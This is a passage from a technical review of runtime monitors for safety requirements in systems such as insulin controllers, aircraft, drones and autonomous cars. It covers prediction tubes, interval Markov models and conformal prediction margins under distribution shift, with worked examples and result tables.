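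The width of the tube depends on how the team disables connections and how many it disables. Choosing these settings by how often the tube contains the true path favours wide tubes, which cross the safety limits too easily. Dong and colleagues instead use a score that rewards a clear and correct verdict on the formula and penalises how far the true path strays outside the tube. For adult patients, this raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.93. F1 here measures how well the monitor identifies stretches that satisfy the requirement, so these figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones for Zhou and colleagues' pancreas monitor.

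The team then compared the tube with a monitor that used only the average path from the same network.

| Patients | Warning time, average path (minutes) | Warning time, tube (minutes) | F1, average path | F1, tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 | 23.0 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Adolescents | 9.2 | 23.1 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Children | 10.6 | 18.7 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Some of the extra warning time comes from a stricter test, since the tube's edge crosses a limit before its centre does. The verdicts also became much more accurate for adults but less accurate for adolescents. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to adolescents' more variable glucose. Violations also occurred in only 23% of the adolescents' data, compared with about half for the other groups, so there were more cases in which a stricter test could raise a false alarm.

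A controller can also use a robustness interval to set the size of its response. Dong and colleagues' controller reduces the background insulin dose by a fifth if the worst predicted glucose path falls up to 20 mg/dL below the limit, and stops it if the path falls further. In simulation, adults' time in the safe glucose range rose from 90.9% to 96.3%, and children's rose from 63.6% to 74.8%. The new controller could also give mealtime insulin earlier, so the robustness interval may not account for all of this improvement. The number of hazardous episodes fell significantly only among adults.

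The tube's main weakness is that its 95% is the network's estimate, with no guarantee. Even if that figure were correct at each of the ten predicted steps, the whole path would stay inside the tube only about 60% of the time, assuming errors at different steps were independent. Errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, so the true figure is probably higher, but it is unknown. The 30 predictions also come from one network with one set of training data, so under unfamiliar conditions they can agree closely and all be wrong. An error margin calibrated on held-out runs can provide a guarantee, as long as conditions do not change.

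### Markov models for states the sensors cannot see

The feasible-set monitor needs the exact state, and a trajectory predictor needs measurements close to the quantities in the formula. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that provides neither. An autonomous plane is landing while vehicles cross the runway, and its cameras report the vehicles' positions with errors. The monitor has to estimate the probability of a collision from these reports.

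A hidden Markov model describes such a system with a finite list of states. For every pair of states, it gives the probability of moving from one to the other in a single step, regardless of how the system reached the first. It also gives the probability of each possible observation in each state. The states are hidden because the monitor receives only the observations. After each observation, the monitor updates the probability that the system is in each state. It then multiplies each of these probabilities by the probability that the state will lead to a violation within the horizon, and the sum is the risk. The monitor raises an alarm if the risk exceeds a threshold.

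Engineers estimate the transition probabilities from sample runs, and a state that rarely occurs provides few samples. A plain hidden Markov model uses a single number for each transition probability, whether it was estimated from ten samples or ten thousand. Skurka and colleagues use an interval hidden Markov model, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound.

### How the intervals learn from data

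The rule for updating the intervals comes from Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Suppose the new data contain N visits to a state, k of which were followed by the transition in question. The rule changes each bound to

(n × old bound + k) / (n + N).

The number n is the strength of the old interval, or how many past samples it counts for. The program stores a lower and a higher value of n for each interval. It uses the higher value if the new frequencies of all transitions out of the state agree with their old intervals. Otherwise, it uses the lower value, which gives the old interval less weight.

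In an invented example, a vehicle approaching the runway will next either stop at the line or creep over it. The initial interval for the probability of creeping is 0.0001 to 0.9999, which rules out almost nothing. The interval's strength, n, is either 5 or 10, as in Suilen and colleagues' experiments. In 100 simulated approaches, the vehicle creeps 10 times. This frequency of 0.10 falls within the interval, so n is 10. The new lower bound is (10 × 0.0001 + 10) / 110, or 0.091, and the upper bound is (10 × 0.9999 + 10) / 110, or 0.182. The two possible strengths then rise by 100, to 105 and 110.

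In the next 100 approaches, the vehicle creeps 30 times. A frequency of 0.30 lies outside the interval, so n is 105, and the new interval is 0.193 to 0.239, entirely above the previous one. If drivers have changed their habits and the true probability is now 0.30, the new interval is still too low, because the first 100 approaches continue to lower it. Suilen and colleagues handle changing systems by capping the strength. A cap of 20 would have given an interval of 0.265 to 0.280 here, which is closer to 0.30 but still below it.

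As the example shows, these intervals may not contain the true probability, which *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also notes. They converge to it if the system stays the same and the number of samples grows without limit, but this doesn't guarantee that the interval contains it after any particular number of samples. Suilen and colleagues also describe intervals with a guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. For 10 creeping vehicles in 100 approaches, the 99% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.26, nearly three times as wide as the first interval above. Covering every transition in the model at once would require even wider intervals.

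### Taking the highest risk

An interval model represents infinitely many ordinary models, one for each choice of probabilities within the intervals. Skurka and colleagues' monitor reports the highest risk that any of these models assigns to the observations so far.

Suppose the camera reports a vehicle as "at the line" whether it is stopped or creeping. The probability that the vehicle is creeping is between 0.09 and 0.18. A creeping vehicle will block the runway within the horizon with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and a stopped one with a probability between 0 and 0.1 (again invented figures). The highest risk is 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1, or about 0.23, and the lowest is 0.09 × 0.6, or about 0.05. A plain model that uses the observed creeping frequency of 0.10 and the mid-range blocking probabilities of 0.7 and 0.05 gives a risk of about 0.12. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, only the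 cautious monitor, which uses the highest risk, raises an alarm.

A real model has far too many combinations to try one by one. The program instead copies the model once for each observation and adds two final states, "violation" and "no violation". It treats each choice of probabilities as a decision made to maximize the probability of a violation. This turns the task into a standard problem for model checkers, programs that calculate exact properties of such models. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of observations.

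Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, this monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor, which uses the true probabilities. The intervals are not guaranteed to contain them, so experiments are needed to test how cautious the monitor is after a finite amount of training. Even the ideal monitor misses some violations, because the observations do not fully reveal the state.

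### Collecting data where the model is uncertain

Ordinary sampling mostly revisits common states, whose intervals are already narrow, and leaves the intervals for rare states wide. Skurka and colleagues direct the sampling with a form of conformance testing, which checks how precise the current monitor is on new observation sequences. For each sequence, the program calculates the highest and lowest risk, such as the 0.23 and 0.05 above. Learning stops when the average gap between them falls below a chosen threshold.

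Until then, the program selects sequences whose gap is too wide and takes an opening part of each. It picks a hidden state the system might have been in after those observations, starts new simulations from that state, and updates the intervals with the results. It then tests the monitor again on new sequences and the ones that failed.

This procedure needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state and record the hidden states. Engineers must also list the states and possible transitions in advance, for example by deriving them from the laws of motion, because the program learns only the probabilities.

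### How well the interval models performed

Skurka and colleagues tested their method on six benchmarks. In the airport models, a plane lands while vehicles cross the runway, and version B models sensor noise in more detail. In the robot models, one robot observes another and must avoid a collision. Snakes and ladders is mainly a sanity check, and the event to predict is reaching the last square.

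| Benchmark | States | Transitions | Observations per test | Horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Two robots, smaller | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Two robots, larger | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Airport A, smaller | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Airport A, larger | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
| Airport B | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

The benchmarks are themselves Markov models, so the team could calculate the ideal monitor's risk and compare the learned monitors with it. Testing on Markov models also favours the method, because a real runway does not consist of a known list of states with fixed probabilities.

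The comparison with plain Markov models supports the use of intervals. On the smaller robot benchmark, the plain model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, whereas the interval model almost always overestimated it. Most of the plain model's errors were small, so the team built an extra benchmark with branches that samples rarely reach. The plain model rated some high-risk situations in this benchmark as low-risk. The interval model overestimated the risk because its intervals were wide in those branches.

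The team also trained two monitors that estimate the risk directly from observations, without a model of the states. One was a regression model, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction. When the model had the full list of states, and excluding the two largest benchmarks, the interval monitor had a lower miss rate than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold and only a modestly higher false alarm rate. The regression monitor's error rates matched the ideal monitor's poorly, and the conformal monitor was much less accurate.

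These results do not show that model-based monitors are better in general. Skurka and colleagues attribute the conformal monitor's poor results to its assumption that the same state always leads to the same future. The interval model also started with the list of states and possible transitions, which the other two did not have. The results suggest that such a list is worth using when engineers can supply one.

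On a simplified version of the larger robot benchmark, directed sampling produced as good a monitor as ordinary sampling did, after exploring about two thirds as many states. On the smaller airport benchmark, it made little difference.

The team timed all the monitors on the larger robot benchmark, with 12 observations and a horizon of 20 steps.

| Monitor | Training time | Time per risk estimate |
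|---|---|---|
| Plain Markov model | 9 s | 1.8 ms |
| Interval Markov model | 110 s with directed sampling, 220 s without | 20 ms |
| Regression | 10 s | 0.003 ms |
| Conformal prediction | 345 s (on a graphics processor) | 1.6 ms |

Twenty milliseconds is fast enough for a system that takes ten readings a second, and the team had not tried to optimise the speed. However, the calculation covers the whole sequence of observations, so it takes longer as the sequence grows. Larger models also slow it down.

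The method was less reliable when the model lacked part of the state. Four benchmarks had "coarse" versions that hid some of the system's variables from the learning program. The convergence proof does not apply to these versions, because two situations with different risks can look like the same state. In coarse snakes and ladders, the interval monitor substantially underestimated the risk for some sequences, and at some thresholds it missed more violations than the ideal monitor. The plain Markov model underestimated the risk for more sequences, and regression had a far higher miss rate.

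Large models caused a different problem because they were hard to learn. Learning on the full version of airport B did not finish within 12 hours. On the larger version of airport A and the coarse version of airport B, every method produced risk estimates far from the ideal monitor's, although the interval model still erred toward overestimating risk. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that violations were too rare in the samples. Engineers who leave out a variable to keep a model small risk underestimating danger, but each variable they include multiplies the number of states the program has to learn about.

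## Setting the alarm margin from past prediction errors

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) provides the guarantee that Dong and colleagues' tube lacks. It uses conformal prediction to set a margin from a trajectory predictor's errors. The direct method applies the margin to the predicted robustness, while the indirect method applies it to the predicted states and then evaluates the formula for the worst case within that margin.

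### The direct method

Engineers cut each calibration run at the point where the monitor would have to evaluate it, and the predictor forecasts the rest. A program then calculates the robustness value for both the forecast and what actually happened. The run's score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. If a car was forecast to stay outside the wall limit by 0.06 metres but stayed outside it by only 0.03, the score is 0.03.

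The conformal rule turns these scores into a margin C. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the next run's score will be no larger than C, which means that

true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C.

The monitor declares the run safe if the predicted robustness is greater than C and raises an alarm otherwise. In the corridor example, the path that ended 0.36 metres from the wall had a predicted robustness of 0.06. If C is 0.10 (an invented figure), the true robustness could be as low as −0.04, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the predicted path obeys the requirement. The alarm means that the monitor can't rule out a violation at the chosen error rate, not that a violation is likely.

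Because the predictor forecasts states, engineers can change the formula without retraining the predictor, as long as they score the calibration runs again. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) instead trains a network to give a low and a high estimate of the robustness directly from the current state, then adjusts this interval with conformal prediction. An interval entirely above zero counts as safe, one entirely below zero as a violation, and one that includes zero as uncertain. The interval can be narrower in predictable situations, whereas C is the same for every run. However, engineers have to train a network for each formula, except that they can combine the monitors for two formulas with "and" or "or" without retraining.

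### Putting the margin on the predicted states

The indirect method calculates a margin around the predicted state, expressed as a distance, for every future step. The true state has to lie within its margin at all H steps, so the method calibrates each step for a failure probability of δ/H, which keeps the probability of a failure at any step at or below δ. The monitor then finds the worst value that each predicate could take within the margins and applies the usual STL rules to those values.

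Suppose the margins for the five predicted positions in the corridor are 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10 and 0.14 metres (also invented). Subtracting them from the predicted distances of 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.42 and 0.36 metres gives worst-case distances of 0.87, 0.65, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.22 metres. The worst-case robustness is −0.08, and the monitor can show that only the last position could break the 0.3-metre limit. With several walls, it could also identify which wall is too close, whereas the direct method returns only the −0.04.

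The direct method is usually tighter, meaning that its lower bound is closer to the true robustness. This is partly because it ignores errors that don't change the smallest margin. For example, a forecast that is 20 centimetres wrong while the car is still 0.9 metres from the wall adds nothing to the score. The indirect method also needs much more calibration data because it divides δ among the time steps. With δ = 0.05 and a horizon of 200 steps, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.00025, so a finite margin requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

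Zhao and colleagues avoid this division. They give each run a single score, its largest error over all future steps, so the indirect method needs no more runs than the direct one. Before taking the largest error, they normalize each step's error by the largest seen at that step in a separate set of runs. Otherwise the most distant steps, where forecasts are worst, would determine the margin for all the others. One version measures errors in the predicted states, and another measures errors in the value of each predicate. In the experiments in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), both versions were less cautious than the original indirect method, giving higher robustness bounds.

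Zhao and colleagues timed the methods on simulated drone swarms. The formula required one drone to avoid the ground and 14 obstacles, reach a goal in time and stay in contact with an observer. Calibration used 500 runs. The times do not include running the trajectory predictor.

| Margin on | Calibration, 5 drones | Calibration, 10 drones | One check, 5 drones | One check, 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
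| Robustness (direct) | 22.6 s | 47.0 s | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| Predicted states | 0.09 s | 0.18 s | 3.1 s | 7.8 s |
| Each predicate | 11.4 s | 22.9 s | 0.09 s | 0.19 s |

The state version is slow at runtime because it has to search for the worst state within each margin. A check that takes three seconds finishes too late to warn of a violation two seconds ahead. The predicate version is fast enough to run alongside the direct method, so it is the more practical way to show what caused an alarm.

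The same team compared three predictors on the five-drone swarm. The least accurate, a transformer, gave the most cautious bounds with every method. The target coverage was 70%, and the margins included an allowance for a small change in flight speed. Over 100 test runs, coverage ranged from 69% to 87% with the direct method. It was 100% for every predictor with both indirect versions, so the indirect bounds were far more cautious than the target required.

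### When the margin goes on before the formula

The penalty for adding a margin at each step grows with the horizon. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) measured this penalty in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, using monitors that must infer distances and speeds from overhead images alone. Their formulas cover the last few steps instead of future ones, but the margins work in the same way.

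Their "early" monitor (the names are descriptive, not theirs) estimates each quantity at the current step, stores the estimates, and applies the margin before it evaluates the formula. Their "late" monitor is trained to estimate the smallest or largest value over a whole window, and applies the margin to that estimate. At a simulated crossroads with three pedestrians, a robot had to keep enough clearance in front of it throughout the window. They used 1,000 calibration runs and δ = 0.1.

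| Steps looked back | Early margin | Late margin | Declared safe, early | Declared safe, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 60.0% | 87.4% |

The robot met this requirement at almost every moment, so nearly all the moments not declared safe were false alarms. Over 16 steps, the early margin must cover the worst of 17 errors and grows to four times the late margin. Over very short windows, the early margin is smaller because a network can learn the current clearance more easily than the minimum over a window. On recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the late margin for front clearance was smaller than the early margin at every horizon tested.

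### Results for an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested their original methods on a simulated F-16 fighter performing a manoeuvre to avoid the ground. The formula required the altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, or two seconds. They trained an LSTM on 1,520 runs, using only past altitudes, and calibrated with 5,680 more at δ = 0.05. With the direct method, the prediction error stayed within the margin in 96 of 100 test runs. Neither method classified as safe any run that later violated the requirement, but the indirect method gave lower robustness estimates. One reason is that, at δ/200, the indirect method's margin for each step is the largest of the 5,680 calibration errors.

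They also tested the direct method on two neural lane-keeping controllers in CARLA, a driving simulator, as the car took a long 180-degree left turn. One controller had learned to imitate an expert and the other used a learned barrier function. The lane requirement limited the car's distance from the lane centre to 2.25 units after the first ten seconds. Under the recovery requirement, whenever the distance reached 1.25, the car had to begin a five-second spell at or below 1.25 within five seconds. They used the same predictor for both requirements, with 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs for each controller.

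| Requirement and controller | Error within the margin | Declared safe but violated |
|---|---|---|
| Lane, imitation | 95 of 100 | 1 |
| Lane, barrier function | 95 of 100 | 0 |
| Recovery, imitation | 98 of 100 | 1 |
| Recovery, barrier function | 92 of 100 | 2 |

The target was 95, and a result of 92 is within the variation expected by chance for samples of this size. Lindemann and colleagues left out the indirect method because, with only 200 runs and δ = 0.05, its margins become infinite beyond a horizon of ten steps. They don't report a false alarm rate for either system, so the experiments support the guarantee but don't show how useful the alarms would be.

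### Which errors the guarantee limits

The monitor misses a violation only when it predicts a robustness above C and the true value is zero or less. The prediction error is then larger than C, which happens in at most a fraction δ of runs. The guarantee therefore limits missed violations as a share of all runs, so it does not ensure good recall. If 5% of runs end in a violation and δ is 0.1, the monitor could miss every violation and still meet its guarantee. Guaranteeing that it misses at most a fifth of them would require setting δ to 0.01, which usually produces a much larger margin.

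This problem occurred in the Waymo test. Hoxha and colleagues calibrated on 1,066 recorded scenes of 8.8 seconds and tested on 567 others. One safety requirement, which looked back over four steps, held at 96% of moments. The late monitor met its 90% coverage target, and 98.5% of the moments it declared safe were safe. Yet it declared 31.9% of the unsafe moments safe. Those errors made up about 1.3% of all moments, well within the permitted 10%.

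### One moment or the whole run

A monitor on a car may check a run ten times a second, which gives it many chances to be wrong. Hoxha and colleagues' figures so far come from a guarantee about one randomly chosen moment in each run, which they calibrate with the error at one random moment per calibration run. They also calculate a stronger guarantee, that the bound holds at every moment of a run with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For this, they calibrate with the largest error in each calibration run. The table gives the results of both for the same Waymo requirement.

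| Guarantee | Monitor | Margin | Moments declared safe | Unsafe moments declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random moment | Late | 2.11 | 85.0% | 31.9% |
| One random moment | Early | 2.25 | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Whole run | Late | 6.02 | 52.0% | 0% |
| Whole run | Early | 5.29 | 46.1% | 0% |

The stronger guarantee eliminated the missed violations in this test, but since the requirement held at 96% of moments, the monitors would have raised false alarms at 44% to 50% of all moments. That rate is far too high for a system that brakes or calls a person at every alarm.

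### An average over calibration sets and situations

Engineers normally calibrate once and keep the margin, as Lindemann and colleagues did in their tests. If the calibration runs are unusually easy to predict, the margin will be too small for every later run, and a guarantee that averages over calibration sets does not rule this out.

A stricter version, which the later survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes, adds a second probability. With a probability of at least 1 − β over the choice of calibration runs, the resulting margin covers at least a share 1 − δ of new runs. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) gives a simple way to achieve this with n calibration runs. Instead of taking the error below which a share 1 − δ of past errors lie, engineers raise that share by

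√(ln(1/β) / 2n).

With δ = 0.1, β = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration runs, the increase is 0.039, so the margin becomes the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st. The increase must be smaller than δ, which here requires at least 150 runs. The 61 or so errors available for Lin and colleagues' corridor would be too few.

Neither version guarantees coverage for a particular kind of situation. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 runs follow a straight corridor and 100 go round a sharp corner. A margin that is large enough in 855 of the straight runs and 45 of the corner runs has 90% coverage overall, but it is too small in 55 of the 100 corner runs, where a warning matters most. More calibration runs in the same proportions would not help, because the straight runs would still dominate the ranking.

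### A separate margin for each mode of behaviour

One remedy is to rank the corner runs separately. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems with several distinct modes of behaviour, such as a car that may turn left, turn right or go straight on at a crossroads. If a right turn is illegal and the other two are safe, a single interval for the robustness has to stretch from clearly negative to clearly positive, so it gives no useful warning about any of the three.

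Their monitor generates many possible futures from the current state using a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic samples. A classifier sorts these futures by mode. For each mode, the monitor calculates the robustness of every future and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

Conformal prediction then corrects this range using only the mode's calibration runs. A run's score is how far its true robustness falls outside the predicted range, and it is negative if the value falls inside. For a range of −2 to 3, a true value of 3.4 scores 0.4 and one of 2 scores −1. The margin, taken from the ranked scores, moves both ends of the range outwards, or inwards if it is negative. With δ = 0.1, each mode's interval contains the true robustness in at least 90% of that mode's runs, on average over calibration sets.

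Every mode now needs enough labelled calibration runs. At δ = 0.1 the minimum is nine, so a mode that occurs in 1% of runs requires about 900 runs in total to make its margin finite. Cairoli and colleagues trained each diffusion model on 3,000 simulated runs, which took about three minutes. For calibration they used 300 runs from each of 600 starting states, which is easy to simulate but would be hard to record on a road.

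The method was compared with a version of itself that treats all futures as one mode. When the modes are separate, the width is the total width of all the intervals, with any overlap counted once.

| Test | Width, one mode | Width, separate modes | Coverage in each mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5, 90.4, 89.9 |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7, 95.3, 96.0 |
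| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9, 86.6, 89.4 |
| Crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3, 92.6, 95.6 |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2, 90.1, 90.3, 88.0 |

Where the modes differed in safety, separate intervals roughly halved the total width, and the monitor always identified the right turn as the unsafe choice. In the test of distance from another car, every mode was safe and the extra intervals only added width. Coverage fell a few points short of 90% in some modes, including both rare routes through the room. Some intervals in the room test were infinite, which at least shows that the monitor has too little information about those routes to judge them.

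The pedestrian in the fourth test might cross, and a tree hid them part of the time. Cairoli and colleagues trained a second generative model on pedestrian behaviour, which the monitor used to keep generating possible paths while the pedestrian was out of sight. This moved the interval for driving straight ahead towards negative values. However, the monitor has to recalculate its margins whenever a new road user appears, because each one changes the formula.

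The intervals show how safe each mode would be, but not which mode will occur. They are enough for a planner choosing between turning left and driving straight. If another driver makes the choice, the monitor has to check every mode that driver might follow, and a single dangerous mode can bring back the false alarms.

The guarantee also depends on how engineers define the modes. If they use a learned classifier, the guarantee holds for the classifier's groups, which may differ from the true modes. In these tests, a trained classifier gave similar results to exact labels, except on the rare routes, which it had trouble telling apart. The guarantee is still an average within each mode, so if turns on ice share a label with turns on dry road, the margin can be far too small on ice.

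## Keeping the margin valid when conditions change

If a road freezes after engineers have calibrated a monitor, its margins are still based on errors made on dry roads. Robust conformal prediction widens the margins in advance to cover any change up to a size the engineers specify. Adaptive conformal prediction assumes nothing about the change and corrects the margins during the run, as each forecast turns out right or wrong.

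### A wider margin for a shift of limited size

The robust method requires a measure of how much the new conditions differ from the old. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two conditions. Suppose that 70% of forecast errors used to be small, 20% medium and 10% large, and that the shares are now 62%, 22% and 16%. The share of small errors has fallen by eight percentage points, and the other two shares have risen by a total of eight, so the distance is 0.08. The distance ranges from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with no possible outcomes in common.

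*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* assumes that the distance between the old and new trajectories is at most ε. The distance between the old and new forecast errors is then at most ε too, because applying the same calculation to both sets of trajectories can hide differences but can't create them. A margin that covers 95% of the old errors therefore covers at least 95% minus ε of the new ones. To be sure of covering a share 1 − δ in use, engineers have to aim for 1 − δ + ε in calibration. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, work out this case explicitly. With n past errors, the margin is the error at rank

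⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

The guarantee is otherwise the same as for the simple method.

The rank must not exceed n, so a larger ε requires more calibration runs. The minimum number of runs is (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε), rounded up. The table lists this minimum for δ = 0.1.

| Permitted shift ε | Fewest calibration runs | Rank among 999 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 950 |
| 0.08 | 49 | 980 |
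| 0.09 | 99 | 990 |
| 0.099 | 999 | 999 |
| 0.1 or more | no number is enough | none |

Once the shift ε reaches the permitted failure rate δ, no finite margin is safe, however much data is available. A shift of size ε allows a fraction ε of the new runs to behave in ways that never occurred in calibration, with errors of any size, and these runs alone can then account for all the permitted failures.

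The original indirect method divides δ among the H future steps, so it would need ε to be below δ/H. The newer indirect methods only need ε to be below δ. In a test with a simulated robot arm, δ was 0.2 and the horizon was 13 steps, so the original method's limit was about 0.015. The estimated shift was 0.076, which is above that limit but below δ.

### Where the size of the shift comes from

The robust method's developers estimated ε in their tests from runs under both conditions. They calculated the forecast errors in each set of runs and turned them into a smooth curve with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every error and adds these up. They took half the area between the two curves as the estimated distance. They repeated this for each of their three ways of scoring errors and used the largest result as ε.

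The robot-arm estimate of ε used 800 runs from each condition. Engineers with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those runs and would not need ε. The developers say that they made the estimates to validate their algorithms, and that in practice ε is a tuning parameter, as is usual in robust control. The guarantee then depends on a guess that nobody can check before deployment.

The robot-arm test also shows how little change the method can tolerate. In calibration, the arm picked up a box from a random point in a square 20 centimetres wide. In use, the square was shifted one centimetre along both axes. The two squares share 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of their area, so the total variation distance between the distributions of starting positions alone is almost 0.10. That would be nearly all of the change allowed by a δ of 0.1. A shift of two centimetres would give 0.19. These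 distances are large because total variation treats any position outside the old square as completely new, however close it is.

The forecast errors changed less than the trajectories did, by an estimated 0.051 for the direct method, presumably because a box moved one centimetre is about as easy to predict as it was before. The margin only requires a limit on the change in the errors, so engineers should estimate that change instead of the change in the trajectories.

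### Tests with small, known shifts

In one test, the developers added random noise to the altitude in a simulated F-16 flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in use. The estimated shift was 0.142 and the target coverage was 80%. With 2,000 calibration errors, the robust margin is the 1,885th smallest error, while the uncorrected margin is the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions of the direct method, only the robust margin reached the target. The indirect methods reached it without correction because their margins were larger than necessary.

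Zhao and colleagues extended the method to drone swarms whose target speed was 6 in calibration and 5.9 in use. They again aimed for 80% coverage and used 500 calibration runs, so the plain margin is the 401st smallest error.

| Requirement | Estimated shift | Rank of the robust margin |
|---|---|---|
| One drone in a swarm of 5 | 0.172 | 487 |
| Drone and its communication links, swarm of 5 | 0.140 | 471 |
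| The same, swarm of 7 | 0.077 | 440 |
| The same, swarm of 10 | 0.145 | 474 |

For the one-drone requirement, the robust direct margin's coverage centred above 80% over 50 repetitions. In the five-drone swarm, the plain margin fell short of its target coverage when the requirement included communication. The correction therefore worked, but a speed change of less than 2% was enough to make it necessary. With δ = 0.1 instead of 0.2, three of the four shifts would have been too large for the method.

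The shift also depends on the predictor, so engineers can't choose ε from their knowledge of the environment alone. Zhao and colleagues compared three predictors under the same change in speed, and the largest estimated shift was 0.217, which is too large for the 80% target used in the other tests.

### Shifts too large for the robust method

Lin and colleagues used the same method to estimate the shifts in their two driving simulations, with a coverage target of 90%. For each simulation, the table lists the estimated shift, the lowest coverage a plain 90% margin could have under a shift of that size, and the coverage they measured for that margin.

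| Conditions | Estimated shift | Lowest coverage allowed | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, ordinary | 0.142 | 76% | 92% |
| Corridor, 3 beams missing | 0.169 | 73% | 89% |
| Corridor, 5 beams missing | 0.209 | 69% | 88% |
| Corridor, noise up to 0.9 | 0.251 | 65% | 74% |
| Corridor, noise up to 1.0 | 0.243 | 66% | 72% |
| Race track, 1 other car (ordinary) | 0.159 | 74% | 83% |
| Race track, up to 2 other cars | 0.308 | 59% | 72% |
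| Race track, up to 3 | 0.354 | 55% | 64% |
| Race track, up to 4 | 0.378 | 52% | 65% |
| Race track, up to 5 | 0.454 | 45% | 64% |

Every estimate is above 0.1, so the robust method could not guarantee 90% coverage in any of these conditions. With five other cars, the coverage target would have to be below 55%.

Even the ordinary conditions exceeded the limit, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it isn't safe to assume the shift will be small. However, part of the 0.142 may be sampling noise, because the corridor's calibration set had only about 61 errors and finite samples differ even when they come from the same source.

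The measured coverage was always better than the worst case. With five beams missing, it was two points below the target, although the estimated shift allowed a drop of up to 21 points. Total variation includes every difference between old and new errors, even harmless ones. When Lin and colleagues retrained the predictor for the noisier corridor, the plain margin's coverage rose from 72% to 87%, but the estimated shift also rose, from 0.243 to 0.321.

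They tried the robust method anyway, setting ε to 0.08 in the corridor, and reported coverage of 36% to 41%. These figures are hard to believe. With about 61 errors, that ε makes the margin equal to the largest error, and a larger margin can't cover fewer cases than the plain margin, which covered 72% to 92%. Something other than the method's assumptions must have differed between the two tests, so these figures and the low recall reported with them aren't evidence against robust conformal prediction.

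### Correcting the error level after each forecast

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the need for a limit on the shift. Their method keeps a working error level, δₜ, which takes the place of δ in the calculation of the margin. After each outcome, the program updates it:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ is a learning rate, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A lower working level gives a wider margin.

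Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 and start the working level at 0.1. If the first error exceeds the margin, the new level is 0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955. If the error stays within the margin, the new level is 0.1 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.1005. The decrease is nine times the increase, so the level holds steady when one error in ten exceeds the margin.

With 99 errors on the list, one failure lowers the level to 0.0955, which moves the margin only from the 90th smallest error to the 91st. Ten failures in a row would lower the level to 0.055 and move the margin to the 95th. Lin and colleagues' monitor also adds each new error from the current run to the list. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) keeps only the most recent errors, so errors from old conditions drop out of the ranking.

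A higher learning rate adjusts the margin faster but makes it swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it gave fairly stable levels and still responded to shifts in their daily share-price data. Their theory suggests a rate proportional to the square root of the change from one step to the next, but engineers seldom know the size of that change.

### What the bound guarantees in a short run

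Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on the number of failures that holds for any sequence of data. Over T steps with F failures, the updates change the working level by γ(δT − F) in total. The level starts at δ and can't fall below −γ, because once it is negative the margin is infinite, no error can exceed it, and the level must rise. Rearranging gives

F ≤ δT + (δ + γ)/γ.

With Lin and colleagues' settings, the last term is 21, so a run of any length can have up to 21 failures more than the target rate allows. That hardly matters over 10,000 steps, but a corridor run lasts at most 200. Over 200 steps, the limit is 20 + 21 = 41 failures, so the guaranteed average coverage is only 79.5%, against a target of 90%.

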